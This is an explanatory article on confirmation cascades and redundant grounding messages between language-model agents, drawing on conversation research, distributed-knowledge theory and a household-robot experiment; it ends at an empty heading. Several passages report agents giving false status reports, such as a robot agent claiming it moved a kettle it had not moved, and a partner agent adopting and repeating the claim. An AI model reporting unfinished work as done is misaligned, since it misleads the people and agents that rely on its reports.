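# Confirmation cascades and repetitive grounding messages between language-model agents

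## What confirmation cascades and repetitive grounding messages are

Confirmation cascades and repetitive grounding messages are two patterns in the messages AI agents send each other while they work. In a confirmation cascade, one agent confirms something, the other confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues although neither has anything to add. A repetitive grounding message repeats information the receiver already has, such as that the file is ready, that the plan has not changed, or that the sender is still waiting. People do both at the end of phone calls, but usually stop after a turn or two. Agents do not always stop so soon. Every message takes computing time to write and read, and the agents may be confirming something false.

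### Agents and their messages

A language model takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot open a file or move a robot. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The surrounding software carries out whatever action the model writes, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and runs the model again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical steps: the agent receives a task, thinks by writing out a plan, acts through a tool and observes the result. It can then plan again.

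An agent's context is the text its model reads at a given step. Here, an agent "knows" that a file exists if its context contains that fact. Two agents working on the same job have separate contexts, and a message can carry a fact from one to the other. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid did housework together, each with its own partial map of the house. When one sent a message, the software inserted it into the other's context at the next planning step, alongside the record of that agent's own actions. Receiving a message was also one of the events that triggered a new planning step, so even a bare acknowledgement made the receiving model run again.

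Commercial tools work similarly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature for running several agents as a team. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each team member has its own context and a mailbox file, and the software delivers new messages automatically. If the write to the mailbox fails, the sender gets an error. The absence of an error therefore shows that the message reached the mailbox, but not that the receiving model will interpret it correctly or act on it. An acknowledgement is useful for checking this.

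Both systems let agents write free-form messages in ordinary language, with no required fields, length or type. An agent might write that it has looked at the import script, that the script should be fine now, and that its partner can go ahead. A structured message reports the same work in fixed fields or types, for example an action (repair of the import script), a state (finished) and a result (41 of 41 tests passed). The result field requires the agent to include the test outcome, which the free-form message left out.

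Messages between agents vary in how structured they are. Bai and Shi (2026), in *MAS-PromptBench*, compare free-form messages with two stricter formats. In one, the sender fills in a few slots, such as status, evidence and next step, in ordinary language; in the other, the sender picks the content of each slot from a finite set of options. They point out that receivers see only what senders wrote down, so a vague or repetitive format may hide what matters. *MASBench* (2026) describes an even stricter format for agents that carry goods to a warehouse. The software writes a line giving the sender's position, load, goal and intended action, then adds an observation drawn from the available evidence, and the model writes only one short sentence. Agents can still repeat themselves in any of these formats, for example by sending the same completed form several times.

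The idea of typed messages is much older than language models. Sander and colleagues trace it to KQML, a language from the early 1990s in which software agents marked messages with operations such as "ask" and "tell", and to its successor, FIPA ACL, which drew on the theory of speech acts. A speech act is what a message does, such as setting out a plan, reporting a status, confirming, asking or correcting. Sander and colleagues add that no standard for language-model agents is universally accepted yet.

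### Common ground and the useful read-back

The term "grounding" comes from the study of human conversation. Common ground is what the parties know and take each other to know. Grounding means adding to it by establishing that the other party has understood what one said. Because understanding is never perfect, *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) requires only that it be "sufficient for current purposes". For example, a telephone number needs more careful confirmation than gossip, for which a nod is enough.

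One of their examples is a call to directory enquiries in Britain. The operator gives the number, Cambridge 12345, the caller repeats the digits, the operator confirms them, and the caller says thank you. In the study the example comes from, callers read the number back more than 70 per cent of the time. The operator already knows the number, but the read-back shows what the caller heard, so the operator can correct a mistake such as 12354. If the caller reads the number out again after the operator has confirmed it, the operator learns nothing new unless the line is bad.

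A message can repeat earlier content and still inform. Walker argued this in the 1990s in *The Effect of Resource Limits and Task Complexity on Collaborative Planning*, using recordings of a radio programme on personal finance. She counted an utterance as informationally redundant if an earlier one had stated or implied its content, and found that about 12 per cent of utterances were redundant. In one example, an expert tells a caller that she can move some savings "without penalty", and the caller repeats the two words. The repetition shows that she heard them and, Walker argues, that she accepts them. Other redundant utterances spelled out an inference the listener might have missed, or reminded the listener of a known fact when it mattered.

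Anthropic notes that language models recall information from their context less accurately as the context grows. A well-timed reminder may therefore help an agent whose context holds a long log, although every reminder also makes the context longer. This makes the phrase "what the receiver already has" a little imprecise, because a fact can be in an agent's context without affecting what the agent does next. Someone reading the transcript can't be sure which facts have no effect.

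### An invented exchange

Grounding messages, such as acknowledgements and read-backs, are meant to establish or check common ground. The following example shows where they stop being useful. Two agents are moving a library's records to a new catalogue. Agent A converts the records, and agent B checks them. Their messages follow one another within a minute or so.

| | Message | What the receiver learned |
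|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reports that the records for the 1990s are in a file named "nineties", 4,212 of them | Where the records are and how many there should be |
| 2 | B acknowledges, reads back the file name and the figure, and adds that it is starting to check | That B has the report, has it right, and is starting |
| 3 | A replies that 4,212 is correct | That A saw the read-back and found no mistake in it |
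| 4 | B thanks A and confirms that the file is ready for checking | Nothing |
| 5 | A confirms that the file is ready and that B is checking it | Nothing |
| 6 | B reports its status: it is checking the file | Nothing |
| 7 | A acknowledges the status and repeats that the 1990s are finished on its side | Nothing |
| 8 | B reports that record 310 has no author | That record 310 needs repair |

The answer becomes "nothing" at message 4. Message 3 is a borderline case, worth sending only if a wrong count would do damage.

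Messages 2 to 5 form a confirmation cascade, a run of messages in which each confirmation prompts another and little or nothing new is added. Messages 4 to 7 are repetitive grounding messages, which are grounding messages or status reports that repeat what the receiver already has. The terms overlap, but a single message can be repetitive without being part of a cascade, as message 6 is, because it doesn't reply to anything. Similarly, if an agent posted the same status at every step to a partner that never replied, its messages would be repetitive but wouldn't form a cascade, since none of them would prompt a confirmation.

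Whether a message is informative depends on its timing as well as its wording. If B had sent message 6 an hour later, when A had some reason to suspect that B had crashed, the same words would have been informative.

Effective information transfer is the part of a message stream that gives the receiver true, task-relevant information it lacked. In this exchange, four of the eight messages contribute to it, one only slightly. The message A needs to act on comes last, after A has received two unnecessary messages and sent two pointless ones.

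### Redundant and false confirmation

Messages 1 to 3 in the example could read the same even if the conversion had failed, the file "nineties" were empty, and agent A had still reported success. B took the figure of 4,212 from A's message, so reading it back shows that B received the message but is no evidence about the file. After message 3, both agents would proceed as if 4,212 records were waiting.

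Messages 4 and 5 in the first version are redundant confirmations, which waste effort because they confirm something true that the receiver already had. Message 2 in the second version is a false confirmation, which spreads an error because what it confirms is untrue and both agents now treat it as settled. Messages 4 and 5 in the second version are both redundant and false, since they tell the receiver nothing new and leave more copies of the falsehood in both agents' contexts. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this sort of repetition as social reinforcement, one of the ways a local error spreads through a group of agents. Deleting the surplus messages would save effort in either version, but somebody would still have to open the file to correct the error in the second.

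Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report a real case in which two agents, a robot and a humanoid, had to collect a kettle, a lamp and a backpack in the entryway of a house. At the first step, the robot falsely reported that it had moved the kettle, while the humanoid truthfully reported that it could not find the kettle. At the next step, the humanoid confirmed that the kettle phase was complete and went on to the lamp. The robot then reported that it did not know where the kettle was. The humanoid "corrected" it, and the robot accepted the correction.

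*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test for whether an agent has adopted a false claim or is only echoing it. The agent has adopted the claim if its output logically entails the claim, or if its conclusion or action would have no basis without it. By this test, the humanoid adopted the false report when it moved on to the lamp.

### Similar names, and the lack of a standard measure

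Three other patterns have similar names or symptoms. In an information cascade, agents copy earlier judgements instead of weighing the evidence. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, diagnose one when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence does. In an error cascade, a mistake passes down a chain of agents, which can happen without any agent confirming anything. A single agent can also get stuck repeatedly calling the same tool with the same arguments, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, and this can happen without another agent or any messages.

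Dongre and Hakkani-Tür use the term "confirmation cascades" in their May 2026 paper but do not define it. They mention it in passing when describing free messaging, a set-up in which a message can accompany any action without using up a step. In the same passage they write of "repetitive grounding behavior". Elsewhere they use "cascade" for runs of near-identical reports that an agent is blocked. These reports confirm nothing, so their usage is looser than the phrase suggests.

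Earlier papers had described similar behaviour under other names. *MARG* (2024), which describes a group of agents that review scientific papers, mentions a "loop of unending pleasantries", and *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive after some steps. A month after Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's paper, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) described an "affiliative loop", in which two models that were supposed to be debating praised each other instead. These may not all be the same phenomenon, since two models chatting without a task have no task status to report or get wrong.

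There is also no agreed way to measure these patterns, and the existing measures give conflicting results. One measure, which Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call information novelty, is the share of the objects named in a message that the sender has seen and the receiver has not. It does not account for earlier reports, so if the robot announces twice that there is a lamp in a bedroom the humanoid has never entered, both announcements get the same score. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because a message gets it whether both agents have seen the objects it names or neither has. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür sort mentions into separate classes to tell these cases apart.

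*Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) instead uses a behavioural test, in which a message is safe to skip if the receiver would rarely answer differently without it. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separately considers whether a message contained enough information, whether the sender picked the right evidence, and whether the receiver used it.

Most of these tests would class message 2 of the library example, the useful read-back, as redundant. Its file name and figure are redundant by Walker's definition, because A had already stated both. A version of information novelty that tracked files instead of household objects would score it zero, because A has seen the file. Under the behavioural test, the system could skip it whenever B had the figure right, which is most of the time. But if B had misread the figure, this message would have exposed the error. A count of redundant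 messages under any of these definitions will therefore include some that were worth sending.

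## Theory: when a confirmation is worth sending and why the exchange may not stop

Any confirmation can be confirmed in turn, so an exchange of confirmations has no natural last message, but people stop after a round or two. Their reasons for stopping help show which confirmations are worth sending, and several of those reasons don't apply to language-model agents.

### How people stop confirming

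Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, divided every contribution to a conversation into a presentation and an acceptance. One person presents something to the other, who accepts it by giving evidence that they understood it. In one example, from recorded British conversations, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. His partner says "pardon", the man repeats the question, and the partner answers that it is only Friday and Monday. On their account, the man had not succeeded in asking his question until his partner answered it and he let the answer stand.

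The trouble is that an acceptance is also something said, so it needs an acceptance of its own. If A says "I'm leaving tomorrow" and B replies "m", why doesn't A reply "m" to that, and B to A, for ever? Clark and Schaefer's answer is that people expect each acceptance to need weaker evidence than the one before. They ranked the evidence roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. repeating the words verbatim
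2. demonstrating what one has understood, for example with a paraphrase
3. acknowledging with a nod or "uh huh"
4. starting on the next relevant contribution
5. continuing to pay attention

A few steps down this list, nobody has to say anything more about the original remark. In one recording, A reads out a book number, "F six two", B repeats it, A says "yes" and B thanks A. Clark and Schaefer report that such exchanges rarely go beyond two or three rounds.

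Clark and Brennan explain that the bottom of the list is a stopping point because moving on and paying attention are evidence of understanding but do not require a separate presentation for the other person to accept. A person who answers a question also shows that they understood it. But the next contribution has to be relevant. In another of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, B asks for the name of a boy whom C has mentioned, C carries on about other pupils, and the question lapses.

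The library exchange between agents A and B starts as a human one would. B reads back the figure of 4,212, and A accepts the read-back with the weaker "that is correct". B should then start checking the file, but instead it confirms in full that the file is ready, which is stronger evidence than the remark it accepts, and A answers with another full statement. In a confirmation cascade the evidence stops getting weaker, so the exchange never reaches the silent forms of acceptance that would end it.

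Traum, in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, doubts that requiring progressively weaker evidence solves the regress. The required evidence must eventually fall to zero, and it is unclear how a speaker distinguishes needing almost no evidence from needing none. Moving on is also ambiguous, because someone who carries on talking may have accepted the last remark or missed it, especially if their next remark would have been just as relevant without it. Traum also objects that the model works best in hindsight. Often nobody can tell whether a presentation is complete until the other party acts, so the model is little help to a program deciding what to send next.

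Traum's own proposal is easier to program. He first assumed that acknowledgements need no acknowledgement, and later extended this to anything that only refers back to an earlier act. If an utterance also adds something new, such as a request, that part still needs a response. Under this rule, the library exchange would end with message 3 at the latest. But the agent must recognise which of its partner's messages only refer back, and a polite free-form message often mixes old and new content.

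### Effort and the medium

People also stop because talking takes effort. Clark and Schaefer, like Clark and Brennan, assume a principle of least collaborative effort: people try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A read-back adds a turn but may save a longer repair later. Clark and Brennan list eleven factors, which they call "costs", that affect this trade-off. The speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, the addressee has to receive and understand it, and both bear the rest, such as delays, changes of speaker and the repair of mistakes.

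How disruptive a confirmation is depends on the medium. On the telephone, a listener can time an "okay" so that it doesn't interrupt, but over a keyboard link the same word may break in on the other person's typing. Being able to see the other person also matters. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis in which people followed up an answer with a remark such as "m" 36 per cent of the time face to face and 50 per cent of the time on the telephone, where they could not nod.

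Few of the things that discourage a person from sending another confirmation apply to agents. A fourth acknowledgement takes a language model a few dozen tokens (words or parts of words), and neither weariness nor embarrassment holds it back. Agents also lack the silent ways of accepting. If A can't see B working steadily on the file, B can show acceptance only by sending a message. When the software also runs the receiving model each time a message arrives, as it did for the household robots, the model has an occasion to reply even when it has nothing to say.

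Hildebrandt (2026), in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*, applies this research to language-model agents that would assist the staff of a nuclear power plant. Hildebrandt describes one failure, the echo loop, in which each agent's output triggers another's and the agents have no signal for when to stop. Among other controls, Hildebrandt proposes a "pass" message for an agent that has considered speaking and has nothing to add. The agent can send a pass in place of silence, but the software must then avoid treating it as a reason to run all the other agents again. Hildebrandt is arguing for a design and does not establish how often such loops occur.

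An exchange can also run longer when the two parties have different standards for how sure they must be that something was understood. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who is teaching a five-year-old a game and keeps testing the boy's understanding long after the boy is satisfied. The same could happen between two agents if only one is instructed to verify everything.

### The coordinated attack problem

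Computer scientists have studied the regress in a stricter form. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) starts from a puzzle about two generals camped on opposite hills. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose by attacking alone, so neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. The puzzle is how long they need to agree on an attack on a night when the messenger gets through every time.

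The two generals never manage to coordinate their attack. General A sends a message to attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that it arrived. General B receives it and sends an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore acknowledges the acknowledgement, and is left with the same doubt that B had.

To prove this, suppose some plan works with a certain number of delivered messages. Whoever sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals attack only together, the other must attack even if the last message is lost. That message was therefore unnecessary, and the plan works with one fewer. Repeating the argument removes every message, but with no messages B would never learn of the attack, so no such plan can exist.

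Halpern and Moses connect the coordinated attack problem to levels of knowledge. At the first level, everyone in a group knows a fact. At the second, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when all of these infinitely many levels hold. This is stricter than common ground in everyday conversation, which only has to be good enough for the purpose. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level, so no finite number of acknowledgements over an unreliable link is enough.

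The higher levels can matter in practice, as another of their puzzles shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both know that somebody is muddy, but Alice doesn't know that Bob knows it, because her own forehead might be clean. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice works out from Bob's "no" that he must have seen mud on her, Bob reasons the same way from hers, and both say yes the second time. They could never have worked it out without the announcement. The father told them only what each already knew, so a check for facts the receiver lacks would have marked his message as redundant unless it also counted facts about who knows what.

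### How far the problem applies to agents

The uncertainty that keeps the generals confirming probably explains few confirmation cascades, because their puzzle depends on messengers who get lost. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) considers what happens when every message arrives within a fixed time and the generals only need to attack at nearly the same moment. General A sends the order and attacks at once, and B attacks on receiving it. This takes one message and no acknowledgement. If delivery is certain but may take any length of time, the same plan still guarantees that B attacks eventually.

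Most agent frameworks deliver messages reliably, but strict common knowledge is still hard to reach. Fagin and colleagues show that if a message may take up to a nanosecond to arrive, each further round of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another nanosecond, and the rounds never end. They also show that if Alice and Bob share a clock and Alice timestamps the message, it becomes common knowledge that she sent it as soon as the maximum delivery time has passed, even if Bob doesn't reply. In practice no two clocks agree perfectly, but for most purposes the difference is too small to matter.

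Ordinary work rarely needs common knowledge. In the library, B must know that the file is ready, and A may want to know that B has taken over, which takes two messages. Two agents that must change the same database at the same instant would need more, and their designer would do better to give them a shared clock or a lock than to have them exchange more messages.

Halpern and Moses note that if processors base their knowledge on the contents of one common memory, whatever one of them knows is common knowledge, so the levels of knowledge no longer differ. A message log shared by agents comes close to such a memory but falls short of it. Hildebrandt points out that agents in one chat room may hold differently summarised histories, and that each works from a snapshot that may be out of date by the time it answers. An acknowledgement can then be useful for showing which version of the log its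 sender had read.

Knowledge in this theory also has to be true. If the file "nineties" is empty, neither agent can know that it contains 4,212 records, and no number of confirmations can create even the first level of knowledge. The generals' problem is about whether a message arrived, so it doesn't apply to false confirmation, where the message arrives but is wrong.

### Preconditions for informing and confirming

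One way to prevent surplus confirmations is to define when an agent may send one. FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, did this in its standard library of message types. For agent i to inform agent j of a fact α, the following must hold:

Bᵢα ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼα ∨ Uifⱼα)

Here B stands for belief. The first part requires i to believe α. The second requires i not to believe that j already has a view on α, whether a firm belief for or against it (Bif) or an uncertain leaning either way (Uif). The rule for confirming covers a case that this rule excludes. It requires i to believe α and to believe that j is uncertain about it. Another type, disconfirm, tells j that something it believes or half believes is false. The sender chooses each type for its intended effect on j's beliefs.

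Under these rules A may send message 1 of the library exchange, because it has no reason to think that B knows about the file. B may not inform A that there are 4,212 records, since A has just told B so, but B may inform A that it received this figure and is starting work. A may confirm the figure in message 3 only if it takes the read-back as a sign of doubt. The rules forbid messages 4 to 7, which convey that the file is ready, that B is checking it and that A has finished, because the receiver evidently believes all of this without doubt. Message 8, about the record with no author, is allowed because it is new.

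The rules thus pick out the four empty messages, at least when a person applies them. An agent might not do as well, because the second condition for informing requires only that the sender not believe the receiver already has a view. The sender needn't believe that the receiver is ignorant. An agent that doesn't track its partner's beliefs therefore always meets this condition, and could send the same status at every step without breaking the rule.

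The rules also do not prevent false confirmation, because they require the sender to believe a claim but not to have evidence for it. When the humanoid "corrected" the household robot about the kettle, its message met the precondition for confirming, insofar as the humanoid can be said to have beliefs. The humanoid had acted on the claim, and the robot was plainly uncertain.

Language-model agents don't normally keep a list of beliefs that software could check against such rules. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) say that FIPA's language and its relatives declined partly because they depended on formal vocabularies, which made them hard to scale and awkward to connect to web software. They surveyed 18 agent protocols and found good support for transporting messages and defining their format, but little for clarification or verification, which developers have to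 add in prompts or custom code. In many systems, therefore, only the model judges whether the receiver already has a fact, even when the message has a typed format built for language models.

### How older software avoided reply loops

Simple programs that answer messages automatically can also trigger each other's replies, and the designers of chat and e-mail software dealt with this without giving the programs any beliefs. Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a text-chat system from the late 1980s, has two commands for sending text, PRIVMSG and NOTICE. Its 1993 standard forbids automatic replies to a NOTICE. If a program sends its automatic replies as notices, another program that follows the standard will not answer them, and the exchange ends after one reply.

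In e-mail, two people's out-of-office replies can trigger each other. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, starts from the rule that a program must not blindly answer every message. Automatic replies should carry an "Auto-Submitted" header field, and programs should not reply to messages that have this field unless its value is "no". A program should also wait several days before sending the same out-of-office reply to the same person again, with seven days as the recommended default.

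Moore also warns of "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message causes several others, each of which triggers the same fault. Agents in a group chat are vulnerable to this. If each of five agents receives and answers every message from the others, one message produces 4 replies, then 16, then 64. Two agents that answered every message would exchange only one message at a time, but they would continue for just as long.

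These rules are useful because software can apply them without understanding the text. They need some adaptation for language-model agents, since nearly all messages between such agents are automatic, and a ban on answering automatic mail would also stop useful replies. The label would have to mean "no answer needed", and a person or model would have to apply it correctly. Moore's limit on repeated notices suits unchanged status reports fairly well, but a language model may word the same status differently each time, so the software can't rely on comparing the text. A structured status field would make the comparison easier.

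### Sending a message as a decision

Research on team planning treats sending a message as another action, with a benefit and a penalty. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe added a penalty for sending messages to a mathematical model of teams whose members observe different things. Goldman and Zilberstein, in work from 2003 onwards, also weighed this penalty against the value of a message's information to the whole team.

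A much simpler calculation is enough for confirmations. Let V be the value of the receiver having a fact, q the chance that the receiver already has it, and c the cost of the message. The message helps only if the receiver lacks the fact, so its expected net value is V(1 − q) − c, and it is worth sending when this is above zero. The table uses V = 10 and c = 1 and shows the result as the sender becomes surer that the receiver has the fact. The remaining doubt in each row is at most a tenth of that in the row before.

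| Chance q that the receiver has the fact | Net value when c = 1 | Net value when c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.995 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.9995 | −0.995 | 0.005 |

With a cost of 1, the sender should stop once q reaches 0.9. With no cost, every message is worth sending as long as any doubt remains. This suggests an answer to Traum's question about how weak evidence becomes no evidence. Each round of confirmation removes less doubt than the last, while the cost of a round stays about the same, so eventually another round isn't worth sending. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür mention confirmation cascades in a set-up where messaging is free, which removes this stopping point for the sender.

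The calculation shows what a sensible sender would do, and that such a sender has no reason to stop when messages are free. It doesn't show that language models calculate this way. A model may send an unnecessary confirmation because it has learned to be polite, without estimating q.

High stakes justify more confirmation. If V is 1,000 instead of 10, a message with q = 0.95 is worth 49 after its cost. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) worries about the opposite of cascades, that communication through AI agents offers too few chances to catch a misunderstanding. Abbaschian cites research finding that people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian then imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to write to a defence ministry without specifying whether the ministry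 should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, and the ministry's assistant takes the letter as an order without anyone checking what the head of state meant.

Both worries can be justified in the same system. Agents may confirm a dozen times that they have received a letter without asking what an ambiguous word in it means. That question would have a high V and a low q, whereas another acknowledgement of receipt has neither.

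The formula so far assumes that the fact is true. Suppose instead that it is true with probability p, and that a receiver that adopts it when it is false suffers a loss L. The net value becomes (1 − q)(pV − (1 − p)L) − c. With V = 10 and L = 40, pV − (1 − p)L is zero at p = 0.8. Below that, telling the receiver does more harm than good even when c = 0. An agent can raise p by checking the file. Repeating the claim, or hearing its partner repeat it, doesn't change p, although an agent that mistakes the repetition for independent evidence may think p has risen.

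### What the readers pay

Pynadath and Tambe proved that when sending messages carries no penalty, a team can do no better than to share every observation. The result assumes ideal team members, who lose nothing by receiving a message they don't need. It also concerns observations, which are usually new to some team member, whereas confirmations often aren't. Even if the sender incurs no penalty, an unneeded message burdens the language model that receives it, because the model has to read it.

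The model usually reads it more than once, because a message that stays in the history costs its length every time the model runs. Suppose that k agents share a history, messages arrive one at a time, each has m tokens, and every agent runs once after each message. After the first message each agent reads one message, after the second it reads two, and so on. By the time n messages have arrived, the agents together have read

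k × m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens of messages. With 2 agents and 100 messages of 50 tokens, they have written 5,000 tokens and read 505,000. With 5 agents they have read about 1.26 million. Because the total grows roughly with the square of n, cutting the number of messages to 50 in the two-agent case reduces the reading to 127,500 tokens, about a quarter.

These figures are for software that keeps the whole history without summarising it. Many providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed, which reduces the bill but doesn't shorten the context.

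The reading that a message causes can be included in c, at one unit for every 10,000 tokens read. Take the message with V = 10 and q = 0.95, which is worth 0.5 before c is subtracted. If it is 50 tokens long and stays in the context of two agents that will each run 100 more times, they will read 10,000 tokens because of it. Then c is 1 and the message has a net value of −0.5, even if sending it adds nothing to c. If each agent has only 10 runs left, c is 0.1 and the net value is 0.4. The same confirmation is therefore worth less early in a long job than near the end.

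A message uses even more compute if it triggers a run that would not otherwise have happened, because the receiving model then reads its whole context, not just the new message. If the context holds 20,000 tokens, a two-word "thank you" uses two units, four times the value of the 50-token message.

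## The household-robot experiment with costly and free messages

A sender that weighs costs has no reason to stop confirming when messages are free, but a language model may not weigh costs at all. The most direct evidence comes from a household-robot experiment by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, who gave pairs of agents the same tasks with no messages, with messages that took the place of an action, and with free messages. SIGDIAL's conference programme, *Main Conference* (2026), lists their paper among the posters for 3 August.

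When messages were free, the agents sent about three and a half times as many and completed fewer tasks. It is harder to establish how much of the extra talk was repetition, and whether making messages free caused it.

### Two agents in one house

The tasks come from PARTNR, a set of household jobs for two simulated agents. Some only require moving objects. Others require arranging objects in a particular way, doing steps in a particular order, or changing an object, such as by cleaning it. The software reliably carried out each action the models chose, so failures reflect the agents' planning and coordination rather than errors in movement.

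The robot and the humanoid start in different rooms, and each extends its own map as it explores. Both can walk, carry things and open cupboards, but only the humanoid can switch appliances on and off or clean, fill and pour things. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür conclude that neither agent can solve the tasks alone. That holds for tasks that need the humanoid's extra abilities, but either agent could carry a kettle to another room by itself.

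The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the main comparison, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large to see whether the results carried over. All three models date from 2024 and are far less capable than current ones, so today's agents may behave differently.

The experiment had five conditions. In the silent condition, the agents could not exchange messages. In costed messaging, sending a message counted as an action, so an agent that sent one could not walk or pick anything up that turn. In free messaging, the model had to write an action every time it ran and could add a message to it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested both messaging set-ups with two prompts, one telling the agents to send messages sparingly and one encouraging them to send more.

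### Less duplicated work, fewer finished tasks

These are the results for Sonnet. Success is the share of episodes in which the agents met all of a task's conditions, and partial credit is the average share of conditions they met. Conflict is how often the agents chose the same action on the same target when both were choosing their next action.

| Condition | Success | Partial credit | Conflict | Messages per episode |
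|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.706 | 0.755 | 0.941 | 0 |
| Costed | 0.529 | 0.716 | 0.015 | 3.76 |
| Costed, more encouragement | 0.471 | 0.615 | 0.000 | 4.18 |
| Free | 0.412 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 13.35 |
| Free, more encouragement | 0.392 | 0.410 | 0.014 | 19.15 |

The silent agents chose the same action 94 per cent of the time and still did best. Duplicated effort probably did little harm here, because the score depends on whether the task gets done, not how efficiently. If two agents both go for the kettle, one can fail and the task can still succeed. Agents that divide the work have to rely on each other's reports, and a false report can leave part of the task undone.

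The partial-credit scores hint at how the failures differed. Successful episodes earn full credit, so subtracting their contribution from the average leaves the credit earned by failed episodes. By this calculation, failed episodes had met about 40 per cent of their conditions when messages were costly, which is consistent with agents stopping too soon. When messages were free, they had met only 18 per cent, which is consistent with agents going wrong near the start.

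For Haiku and Mistral Large, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür report only the change from silence to costed messaging, so the comparison between costed and free messages is based only on Sonnet. With the change from silence to costed messaging, success fell by 0.368 for Haiku and by 0.050 for Mistral Large.

### How many episodes and how many steps

Some of the printed figures are inconsistent. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür selected 100 episodes in advance and dropped 20 that did not finish in at least one of the messaging conditions. They say the table covers the remaining 80. But 56 successes out of 80 would be 0.700 and 57 would be 0.7125, so the table's rate of 0.706 is impossible. The only number of episodes up to 100 that produces all five success rates is 51, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes. The July 2026 revision still gives 80.

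If there were 51 episodes, the pair with costly messages completed nine fewer tasks than the silent pair, and the pair with free messages completed six fewer than the costly-message pair. That second difference is small. Even if the free-message pair had completed no task that the costly-message pair failed, an exact test would put the probability of so one-sided a result arising by chance at about 3 in 100.

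The claim that the fall in success is statistically significant for every model also fails for Mistral Large. Its fall of 0.050 in 80 episodes is four episodes. If those were the only four that changed, all for the worse, the exact p-value would be 0.125, far above the reported bound of 0.01. Haiku's fall of 0.368 doesn't correspond to a whole number of episodes out of 80. Sonnet's fall is 0.100 in the paper's comparison of models but 0.177 in its main results, presumably because the comparison uses a different set of episodes. The poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür uses 0.177 for both the comparison and the main results.

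The poster and the first version of the paper give each episode a budget of 2,000 simulator steps, while the July revision gives 10,000. One of the printed episodes, number 771, lasted 6,869 steps, so its budget cannot have been 2,000.

### Scoring whether a message carried news

To find out whether messages carried news, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür used information novelty and a second score that builds on it. In symbols, let M be the set of objects that a message names, S the set its sender has seen, and N the part of S that the receiver has not seen. Information novelty is then

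IN = |M ∩ N| / |M|

where the bars stand for the number of objects in a set. A message that names four objects, two of them in N, scores 0.5.

A sender can get a high score by luck. If the receiver has seen very little, almost any object the sender names will be new to it. Belief-sensitive messaging, or BSM, allows for this by subtracting the share of new objects among everything the sender has seen:

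BSM = Pr(v ∈ N | v ∈ M) − Pr(v ∈ N | v ∈ S)

The first term is the chance that an object v is new to the receiver if the message names it, and the second is the chance that it is new if the sender has seen it, whether or not the message names it. Suppose the sender has seen 20 objects, five of which are new to the receiver, so the second term is 0.25. If half the objects named in the message are new, BSM is +0.25. If none are, BSM is −0.25. A positive score is meant to show that the sender favors objects that are new to the receiver.

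The agents labelled most of their messages by speech act, such as status report or confirmation, so each type could be scored separately.

| Speech act | BSM, costed | BSM, free |
|---|---|---|
| Status | +0.001 | −0.194 |
| Confirm | −0.009 | −0.252 |
| Blocked | −0.065 | −0.156 |
| Correct | 0.000 | −0.118 |
| All messages | −0.085 | −0.232 |

Plans scored −0.155 with costly messages and lower with free ones. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür describe status reports as the main carrier of information when messages were costly. That is generous, because the reports' score of +0.001 means only that they named new objects about as often as a random choice would. With free messages, the reports' score fell to −0.194. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute this drop to agents repeatedly sending nearly identical reports, which they call "ritualized re-announcement".

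### What the scores can detect

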